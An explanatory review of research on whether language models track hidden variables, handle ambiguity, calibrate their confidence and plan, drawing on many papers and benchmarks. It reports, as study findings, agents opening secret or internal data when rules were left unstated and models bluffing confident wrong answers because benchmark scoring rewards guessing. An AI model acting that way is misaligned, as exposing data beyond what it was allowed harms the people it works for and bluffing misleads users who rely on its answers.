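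### Do the findings carry over to large models?

These networks are tiny by today's standards, and outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on the most advanced closed models because they can't see the activations. Shai and colleagues point out that a network modeling natural language wouldn't have room to store a probability for every hidden state.

*Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026) suggests that networks save space by keeping separate beliefs about independent variables. Ten variables with three values each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, but storing each variable's probabilities separately takes only 20 numbers, two per variable, because the third probability follows from the other two. This loses information when the variables depend on one another. For example, if a patient has chest pain, ruling out a clot makes pneumonia more likely, but separate probabilities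 for the two illnesses don't record that link.

Some evidence comes from language models that nobody trained specially for the experiment. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that their activations trace curved surfaces that encode what the models have inferred about a series of numbers, such as its average and spread. So far, this evidence covers only numbers. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for similar shapes, but for natural language nobody has the correct probabilities to compare the shapes with.

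Larger networks predict text better, so they are unlikely to have lost the ability to represent alternatives. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) finds that larger models tend to produce more of the valid answers to an ambiguous question. The blanket claim that language models have no latent variables is therefore very probably false. But this evidence doesn't show whether a frontier model (one of the most capable available) sensibly weighs a clot, pneumonia and a strained muscle as possible diagnoses.

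### Good predictions from the wrong variables

A network can also predict well using the wrong latent variables. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits of planets, and it predicted their paths very accurately. In Newton's theory, the hidden quantity behind those paths is the gravitational force,

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To test whether the network had picked this up, the researchers looked at how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information. Its predictions of the force followed a law that made no physical sense. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), this happened even with a network the size of GPT-2 and 20 billion tokens of training data. That paper looks for the reason in the network's inductive biases, its tendencies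 to prefer some kinds of solution to others.

The result is compatible with the experiments on belief states. An ideal predictor has to distinguish between pasts that lead to different futures, such as those of two planets at the same point but moving at different speeds, but it doesn't have to describe the difference in terms of forces. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses decades before Newton explained why, and the ellipses are enough to predict their paths until something unusual happens, such as another star passing nearby.

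Vafa and colleagues also worked on a model that was trained on New York taxi journeys and gave usable directions. But the map they reconstructed from its internal state included flyovers and connections between streets that don't exist, according to Communications of the ACM. When roads were closed, the model suggested impossible routes. Critics have a stronger case here than when they say that latent variables are absent. The variables a model learns may work in familiar cases but fail as soon as the situation changes, which is often when a plan is needed.

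### Listing the readings on request

"I saw the man with the telescope" implies that the man had a telescope on one reading but not on the other. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of difference to build AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 examples annotated by linguists. Human judges accepted 32% of GPT-4's explanations of the possible meanings, compared with 90% of the linguists'.

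*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten later but still fairly old models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For instance, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models could identify the ambiguous ones, often catching 60–80% of them.

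The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so their judgment is only weak evidence that a question is ambiguous. Suppose a model flags 75% of the ambiguous questions and 60% of the clear ones. In this set, 57.5% of the questions are ambiguous, so a flag raises the chance that a question is ambiguous from 57.5% to only about 63%.

The wording of the test also matters. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that one-word answers can understate what models can do, because many models favour a particular answer, such as "yes". Letting models reason before they answer generally helps, but the task stays hard.

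Newer models do well with more guidance. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and other models on business problems that each contained exactly three ambiguities. The models received a list of ambiguity types and some worked examples. All of them were nearly perfect at spotting vague definitions and contradictory facts. They differed much more on ambiguous wording, and GPT-5.1 missed some cases because it was cautious about flagging them.

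Models can often list alternative readings, especially when told what to look for. They are less reliable at judging whether a sentence is ambiguous. It's hard to say how much of this weakness comes from poor internal representations, because the experiments inside networks used different models and sentences from the behavioral tests.

### Guessing instead of asking

The models that recognised ambiguity in Su and Cardie's test rarely acted on it when they simply had to answer. Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but in at most about 5% of ambiguous cases. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less often. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers, so models learn not to mention ambiguity even when they can detect it. Their experiment doesn't test that explanation.

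Asking isn't always the right choice. Let p be the probability that the best guess is right, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of asking. It makes sense to ask if

(1 − p) × L > c

If a model assigns 90% probability to one interpretation of a request and a wrong guess would waste an hour, guessing wastes six minutes on average, so a clarifying question that takes one minute is worthwhile. If a wrong guess would waste only five minutes, guessing wastes half a minute on average and is the better choice. A low rate of clarifying questions is therefore not a failure in itself.

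*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents tasks that lack information they need to finish reliably. With all the information, models solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 64–88% of the software tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide when to ask a human, the best model solved only 38% of the database tasks and 12% of the software tasks. GPT models in particular rarely asked and went straight to writing code.

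Models vary widely in how often they ask clarifying questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions on incomplete office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 asked, it was on average 43% of the way through its actions, which is late if the answer changes the whole job.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied what the instructions left out. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses on 48 tasks, for 20,160 runs in total. With complete instructions, the agent finished the task without breaking any rules in 76.5% of runs.

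| Problem with the instructions | Agent asked | Task finished | Finished within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous rules | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Missing rules | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so asking usually left the task unfinished. Huang and colleagues estimate that if the agents that asked had received complete instructions, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing. When rules were missing, it would have risen only to 3.2%, because so few agents asked. Agents were marked down for breaking rules nobody had told them about, but they could reasonably have checked before opening secret or internal data. In one combination of model and harness, 95%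 of the runs with missing rules exposed such data.

The harness also affects how often agents ask questions. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked questions in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses. This makes it hard to treat the rates as a measure of what a network represents.

When the newest models do ask questions, they often ask about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 computer tasks. Simulated users described the tasks in their own words and often left out requirements. The models could ask up to five questions in each run, but only 24% of their 609 questions were about something the user had left out.

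On average, the models met 68.9% of the requirements when they got the original instructions and 44.1% when they got a simulated user's version. Asking the user more questions would not have solved most of the problem, because in about 60% of the runs that lost points, the agent worked on something the user had mentioned and still got it wrong. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question wasn't enough to recover the loss.

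Research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, also tend to guess when a question lacks detail. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as dates, places and technical terms from questions given to three agents, including one based on GPT-5.4. Most often the agents didn't mention that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their citations remained about as accurate as before, but their reports answered the original question less well. Their searches used fewer words from the question and more that appeared in neither the question nor the documents they had found, which suggests the agents were filling the gaps from their training.

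The claim that models act on alternative interpretations unprompted is therefore the least supported of the claims about interpretations. Current models sometimes do this, but not dependably. A model that doesn't mention an ambiguity may still have represented more than one reading, since the models in Su and Cardie's study often didn't mention ambiguities they could identify when asked.

### Which "he"?

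Worden thinks that conversation depends on what linguists call common ground, and that language models lack it. Common ground is the set of facts that two speakers share and know they share. Suppose Ann and Bob are talking, and Fred is the only other person in sight. If Ann says "he will come", Bob knows she means Fred. If Bob replies "we will set off then", Ann knows "then" means when Fred arrives. Each remark adds to the common ground, and both people update their versions of it together.

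In Worden's view, a language model has only learned the word patterns produced by other people's common grounds. It may switch from one common ground to another mid-sentence if the result still sounds acceptable, so "he" could refer first to Fred and then to someone else. Worden attributes hallucinations to the same problem, because no part of the model stores the information that the conversation is meant to be factual. He proposes a separate module, built with conventional software, to store the common ground explicitly.

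This argument partly assumes that models have no facts or world models, only patterns of words. The Othello and belief-state experiments count against that, because those networks tracked things that never appeared in their input. The claim about stability is harder to dismiss. Gemma-2-2B barely used its earlier reading of a sentence when answering a question about that sentence, roughly as Worden would predict, although most of its answers were right.

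A model can also put common ground into the conversation by writing "I take 'he' to mean Fred", which later tokens can draw on and the user can correct. However, in three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues compared, the agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than those that noticed nothing, possibly because agents noticed only the most serious gaps. A direct test of Worden's claim would follow one "he" through a long conversation and check both the answers and the activations to see whether it still meant Fred.

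## Do models know how uncertain they are?

A doctor considering three diagnoses also has to judge how likely each one is. For a language model, this involves three separate questions. Are the probabilities inside the network calibrated, meaning they match how often the answers are right? When the model writes "I'm 70% sure", is that number accurate? Do the probabilities change as Bayes' rule requires when new evidence arrives?

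A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, as people can. A weather forecaster might write "60%" in a notebook and then announce on television that it will definitely rain.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. Here are some made-up results for 100 answers.

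| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 65% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 70–80% | 30 | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |

The expected calibration error is the sum of the last column, or in symbols

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Here it comes to 14 points. The model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. Its average confidence is 81% and its accuracy 71%, so overall it is overconfident by 10 points.

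The calibration error depends on where the bins begin and end. It can also be zero when the confidence scores don't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. This would happen if the model had given 71% confidence to all 100 answers.

The Brier score avoids both problems. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Stating one's actual confidence gives the best expected score. Someone who is 70% sure has an expected score of 0.21 if they say so and 0.30 if they claim to be certain.

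### Probabilities inside the network

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities of three early language models, T5, BART and GPT-2, were well calibrated on question answering. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

Two years later, Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. The format matters because when every answer is a single letter, a model can't split its probability between two wordings of the same answer, such as "flu" and "influenza".

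For open questions, the Anthropic researchers had the model propose an answer and then assign a probability to that answer being true. This worked fairly well across many tasks. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, the probability that they would know it. That probability rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint. The predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of tasks, which is a problem for a system that is supposed to be general.

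Later training can damage calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints two charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 that show the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The calibration error was 0.007, which is nearly perfect, before reinforcement learning and 0.074 afterwards. This fits Bengio's worry that reinforcement learning pushes a model towards a single answer.

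An overconfident model's probabilities may still contain useful information about its uncertainty. If a model is right less than 95% of the time when it gives one of two options a probability of 95%, developers can raise the temperature. A temperature of 2 turns 95% and 5% into 81% and 19% without changing which option comes first. But developers need questions with known answers to find the right temperature, and it may be wrong for other kinds of questions.

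### Stated confidence

Outsiders often can't see the token probabilities of commercial models, so they ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, used this method and found calibration errors above 70% for every model it tested. The models got most of the questions wrong but nearly always stated high confidence.

More recent models do much better, at least on multiple-choice questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private questions with four options each. Some required the model to imagine how objects move, do precise arithmetic, or recall exact words from well-known books. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

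Guessing at random and stating 25% every time gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and the volunteer scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

The near tie between the best models and the volunteer is misleading, because a Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence between questions improved its score by only 0.040. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by the same method, so varying confidence improved the volunteer's score by 0.103. The volunteer was a good deal better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, this is only one person, and developers have released several stronger models since.

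*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that stated confidence is just more text, and that a model learns how people sound when they are confident but not whether their confidence was justified. This can't fully explain how the best models behave. Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of confidence levels and gave clearly higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, which imitating a confident tone would not produce. The paper has better support for its claim that a model's self-assessment gets worse on unfamiliar material, as it did in the Anthropic experiments.

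Reinforcement learning has trouble calibrating a reasoning model that almost always states a confidence near 95%, because the model rarely writes a lower number, such as 40%, that could be rewarded. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes teaching the model to use a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning, with targets taken from its own repeated attempts at each problem. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks, with several different reinforcement learning methods.

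### Ten answers to the same question

Researchers can gauge how sure a model is by reading its probabilities, by asking it, or by putting the same question to it several times and comparing the answers. The third method is difficult because answers can differ in wording and still agree. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues addressed this problem in a 2024 *Nature* paper with a measure they call semantic entropy.

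The method samples, say, ten answers. A language model then groups together the answers that imply each other, so "It's pneumonia" and "The patient has pneumonia" go into one group. If p_c is the share of the answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ_c p_c · ln p_c

If all ten answers mean pneumonia, H is zero, even if no two use the same words. If six mean pneumonia, three a clot and one a strained muscle, H is about 0.90. If every answer is worded differently, entropy over the exact wordings is about 2.30 in both cases, so it can't distinguish agreement from disagreement.

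Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers. When they compared a wrong answer with a right one, it was higher for the wrong one 79% of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks. The figure was 69% for ordinary entropy and 70% for asking the model whether its answer was true. The models were small ones from 2023, such as LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B.

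Semantic entropy can't catch a mistake a model makes every time. A model that has learned a popular myth will repeat it in all ten answers and score zero. The measure also rises when a question has many good answers, such as "Name a prime number". And somebody has to run the model ten times and compare the results, so the knowledge of its uncertainty is partly outside the model, in the harness.

### Why guessing pays

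Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech explain hallucination with two arguments, one about each stage of training. The argument about the later stage compares models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A student who wants the highest score should therefore guess whenever they don't know the answer.

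With a penalty of k points for a wrong answer, a guess that is right with probability p is worth

p − (1 − p) · k

on average. If k is 3, the guess at 20% now loses 2.2 points. It pays to answer only above a confidence of 75%. In general, to make t the break-even confidence, the examiner should set the penalty at t / (1 − t).

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still have scored a bluff above an honest "I don't know". They think that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help while the main tests reward bluffing. They want the instructions in the main tests to state how confident the model must be to answer, such as more than 75%, and the penalty for errors to match that threshold.

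The argument about pretraining is more surprising, because it implies that good calibration can cause a model to hallucinate. Suppose the training text gives the birthdays of thousands of obscure people. The network learns that a question about a birthday is usually followed by a date. If the text doesn't include someone's birthday, the network can do no better than spread its probability over all 365 dates. Those probabilities are reasonable, but the software then samples a single date, which is almost certainly wrong.

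Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with marking. A network that can write only true statements could also be used to sort true statements from false ones, so writing must be at least as hard as sorting. They prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. It is small for birthdays, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. When facts follow no pattern, the model cannot sort valid statements from false ones, so it will inevitably generate some false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

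It is still possible to build a language model that doesn't hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database attached to a calculator could answer the questions it covers and return "I don't know" for everything else. It would never be wrong, but it would predict text very badly.

### When wrong answers cost points

One widely used test now applies a penalty for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis puts to models without letting them search. The firm instructs models to answer only if they are confident, and scores them by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. The penalty is therefore 1 and the break-even confidence 50%, though the instructions don't state that number.

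In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, at 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right. Jackson and colleagues call this the hallucination rate.

Scores have risen quickly since then. On the same questions, Artificial Analysis later recorded 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-6 Astra later led its ranking with 44. In October 2026 the firm removed the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the harder set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

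Those two numbers imply that Fable 5.2 gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. It fails to get 21 right, so its hallucination rate, the share of those 21 that it answers wrongly, is roughly 57%. A high rate is easy to misread as a sign of poor calibration. A model that is 80% sure of every answer and right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and under this scoring it should answer every question. Its hallucination rate would be 100%, because it never declines a question that it would get wrong.

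A low rate can be just as misleading when read without the score. On the older questions, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a tiny model that presumably declined to answer almost all of them.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). It gave about 1.8 more right answers and about 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Since each wrong answer cancels a right one, the overall score stayed the same. This is what we would expect if the newer model had also started answering questions it had an even chance of getting right. That policy is sensible under this scoring rule, but it would be a bad one for a doctor choosing a dangerous drug.

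Google's models have changed the most. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, or about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. Two Gemini 4 models now have a hallucination rate of 4%, so they give at most four wrong answers per 100 questions, whatever their accuracy. The questions have changed, but that can hardly explain such a large drop.

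The general rankings have also moved slightly in the direction Kalai and colleagues recommend. In the latest version of its main index of model ability, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 5% of the weight to avoiding hallucination and 10% to accuracy on the same questions.

### Training or architecture?

If bad scoring rules cause the bluffing, developers can fix it without redesigning the network. Kalai and colleagues' argument supports this because it doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on transformers, so a rival design fitted to the same text and graded the same way would bluff too. GPT-4 is further evidence, since it lost its calibration through training, with no change to its design. The improvement in the Gemini models is also consistent with this, although Google may have changed their design at the same time.

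But training can teach a model to answer "I don't know" at the right moments only if the network contains some information about which of its answers are doubtful. The Anthropic experiments suggest that large models have this information for familiar kinds of questions and less of it for new ones.

Some errors do come from a model's design. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an older type of language model that uses only the previous two words. After "completely out of", those two words don't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, so the model will be wrong at least half the time when the two are equally common. Today's models have a milder problem of this kind, because they read tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which was built on the same base network but trained to reason, got around the problem by spelling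 the word out letter by letter, and counted correctly.

So the tendency to bluff looks mostly like a product of training. Whether a network revises its probabilities properly is a different matter.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that this ability, called in-context learning, is a form of Bayesian inference.

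The prompt "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo." could be a list of capitals or of largest cities. If the next entry is "Australia: Canberra", only capitals fit, because Australia's largest city is Sydney. The hidden rule behind the list is a latent variable, and each example changes the probabilities of the possible rules. Xie and colleagues argued that networks learn to infer latent variables in pretraining because each document has a consistent topic and style, so predicting the end of a document well requires working out its topic from the beginning. They proved the result for a simplified kind of artificial text, and small networks trained on such text did learn from examples in the prompt.

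In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this using the fact that we can't learn anything about the world from data we made up ourselves.

Recall the machine that makes coins of every possible bias. After one toss that lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. Now imagine the next toss instead of making it. Two times in three we imagine heads, and the probability for the toss after that goes up to 3/4. One time in three we imagine tails, and it goes down to 1/2. On average it is

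(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

which is where we started. This is called the martingale property. Any Bayesian whose data could have arrived in any order has to satisfy it.

The property matters in practice. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of a trial's 100 patients and asks a language model to generate the rest. If the model's predictions drift as it invents more patients, it is adding evidence that didn't come from the trial, and the company may stop a good trial or continue a useless one.

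The researchers gave models up to GPT-4 a series of coin tosses, random numbers or simple patient records, and had them continue the series many times. On coin tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a proper Bayesian when the continuation was short. They drifted out of that range more often when the continuation was twice as long as the original data. With random numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed with the patient records.

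Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the right rate as they received more data. Four times as much data should roughly halve the spread of a Bayesian's estimates. Uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when given little data. The older GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian ideal. It also did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on coin tosses, perhaps because OpenAI had trained those two to follow instructions. If so, the kind of training that worsened GPT-4's calibration may also have worsened its updating.

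These results rule out the claim that the models' in-context learning is exactly Bayesian, but it could still be close to Bayesian. The models tested are now very old.

Transformers' predictions can also change when the same examples are given in a different order, which is un-Bayesian. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, trace this to the part of the network that encodes each token's position, so here the architecture does seem to be responsible. They answer the objection by arguing that the predictions can be Bayesian on average over the possible orders without being Bayesian for each one.

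Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a cruder method that uses only the best-fitting hypothesis and gives far too confident predictions after a few coin tosses. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones, especially when there was little data. This is a fair defence, but a patient's symptoms arrive in one particular order, and the average over the other orders doesn't help that patient much. The defence also doesn't obviously explain the drift, which Falck and colleagues found in averages over many continuations.

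### Teaching a network to update

Small transformers can learn to update their probabilities almost perfectly. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, 2025) reports training them on puzzles whose correct posterior is known and whose answers can't be memorised. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) describes one of these puzzles, in which a network has to work out a secret code that pairs each item on one list with a different item on another. With ten items there are about 3.6 million possible codes. After seeing four pairs, an ideal observer rules out the four items already used and gives each of the other six a probability of 1/6.

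The transformers matched the ideal probabilities to within about a thousandth of a bit. Networks of the same size without attention heads were worse by orders of magnitude. Architecture matters for this kind of updating, and the transformer's suits it well.

Real language models need some help, and Linlu Qiu and colleagues developed a method for this called Bayesian teaching, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. In their task, a model recommends one of three flights to a user and then sees which one the user wanted, for five rounds. The model has to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops.

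The researchers trained one copy of a model on the right answers. They trained another on the recommendations of a simple program that applies Bayes' rule. These recommendations are often wrong in the early rounds, when the program has little information about the user.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared the two copies in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, using Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion weights. The copy trained on the program's answers matched the program on 84% of new recommendations, while the copy trained on the right answers matched it on 69%. The original model did little better than the 33% expected by chance. This measure favours the copy trained on the program's answers, but matching the program is a reasonable goal because it makes the best use of the available evidence. The copy trained on the right answers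 probably did worse because the right answer in the first round depends on preferences nobody could know yet, so training on it mostly teaches the model noise.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then used simple probes to read each copy's beliefs about the user from its middle layers. The probes were more accurate on the Bayesian-trained copy. When the researchers inserted a different belief, for example that the user wants cheap flights, the Bayesian-trained copy correctly changed or kept its recommendation 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the other copy and 50% for guessing.

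They also fed the beliefs they had read from each copy into an ordinary program that picks the best flight. Agreement with Bayes' rule barely rose for the Bayesian-trained copy, from 84% to 86%, but it rose from 69% to 78% for the copy trained on right answers. That second copy had therefore learned things about the user that it wasn't using. Because the two copies began as the same network and did the same task, this is the cleanest evidence that the choice of training signal affects how well a model updates. The task is narrow, though, with at most 625 possible sets of preferences, and even the better copy was not fully Bayesian.

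### Forecasting

Forecasting real events tests calibration and updating together. A forecaster has to weigh the news and state a probability, and can't have memorised the answer because the event hasn't happened yet.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuous forecasting contest scored with a version of the Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. Lower scores are better. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, scored 0.081, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Answering 50% to every question would score about 0.25.

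For scale, a calibrated forecaster who is always 91% sure would score about 0.08, and one who is always 89% sure would score about 0.10. The best human forecasters were therefore ahead by a small but real margin. GPT-4.5 is now several generations old, so the margin has probably shrunk and may have disappeared.

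## Can models plan?

For several years, the strongest evidence that language models lack a mechanism for general intelligence came from puzzles about stacking blocks. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University gave the puzzles to each new model, and most did badly. Kambhampati concluded that language models can't plan. The best models now solve much harder puzzles of the same kind, so his conclusion needs revising, but it isn't obvious how much.

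### Three blocks on a table

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) defines a planning problem by a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a list of facts that are true. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true for the action to be possible, and effects, the facts it makes true or false.

Suppose a robot hand can hold one block at a time. Block C sits on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. To pick up a block from the table, the hand must be empty and the block must have nothing on top of it. Afterwards the hand is holding the block, and the block is no longer on the table. If s is the set of facts that are true now, taking action a leads to

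s′ = (s − delete(a)) ∪ add(a)

where delete(a) is the set of facts the action makes false and add(a) is the set it makes true. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end. The shortest valid plan here has six actions: unstack C from A, put C on the table, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, stack it on B.

The two halves of the goal interfere with each other. Someone who puts A on B first has to take it off again to put B on C, and starting by putting B on C buries A under two blocks, because C is still on A. A planner avoids both mistakes by working out the consequences before it acts. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements when the hand is empty, but ten have almost 59 million, so planning programs explore the most promising ones first. Many of them estimate the distance to the goal by assuming that actions never undo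 anything.

### Retrieval or search?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) note in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Some yes-or-no questions can take any amount of time to settle, such as whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, yet a model starts answering them as quickly as it would answer whether Paris is in France. Kambhampati and colleagues infer that the model can't be working out the answer and is instead producing something similar to answers it has seen, which they call approximate retrieval.

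The researchers distinguish knowing what plans look like from making one that works. A model asked to plan a wedding will mention a venue, a caterer and invitations, and the plan looks fine because nobody executes it line by line. Models have trouble when the steps interact, as they do with the blocks. The researchers found that models guessed valid plans more often under relaxed rules that kept actions from interfering with one another.

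Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that models couldn't repair their plans by checking them. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. It was no better at checking colourings than at finding them. Asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected some correct colourings.

The main test, PlanBench, included 600 problems with three to five blocks and plans of at most 16 steps. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them. By the summer of 2024, the best ordinary language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%.

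The researchers renamed the actions to test whether the models were searching for plans or retrieving them. In Mystery Blocksworld, "unstack C from A" becomes "feast C from A", and stacking becomes "overcome". A planning program treats the two versions as the same problem because it uses only the actions' preconditions and effects. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that no ordinary language model solved even 5% of the renamed problems. When the prompt explained how to translate the new words back into blocks, GPT-4 still solved only 10%.

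That was good evidence that the models relied on familiar words. It was weaker evidence that fixed computation per token caused the failures, since a model that writes out its reasoning can use more computation on harder problems. Kambhampati and colleagues set this aside in a footnote, saying that it changes the prompt or the training. They had also found that asking models to reason step by step barely helped with planning.

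Then OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason in writing. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems, 52.8% of the mystery ones, and 37.3% of those with random strings for names. It solved 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It identified 27 of them as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. They called o1 an approximate reasoner and earlier models approximate retrievers, and pointed out that a free planning program solved every solvable problem in the main test in about a quarter of a second each.

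### Harder problems, checked by machine

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). They generated 45 new problems for each of eight problem types from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. Some of the block problems had hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with no tools, and a validation program checked every plan. Three classical planners had 30 minutes per problem and eight gigabytes of memory.

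Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of the classical planners and winner of one of the competition's tracks, solved 234. The last column of the table gives Gemini's results when random strings replaced all the names.

| Problem type | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restack blocks (Blocksworld) | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Make and serve sandwiches (Childsnack) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
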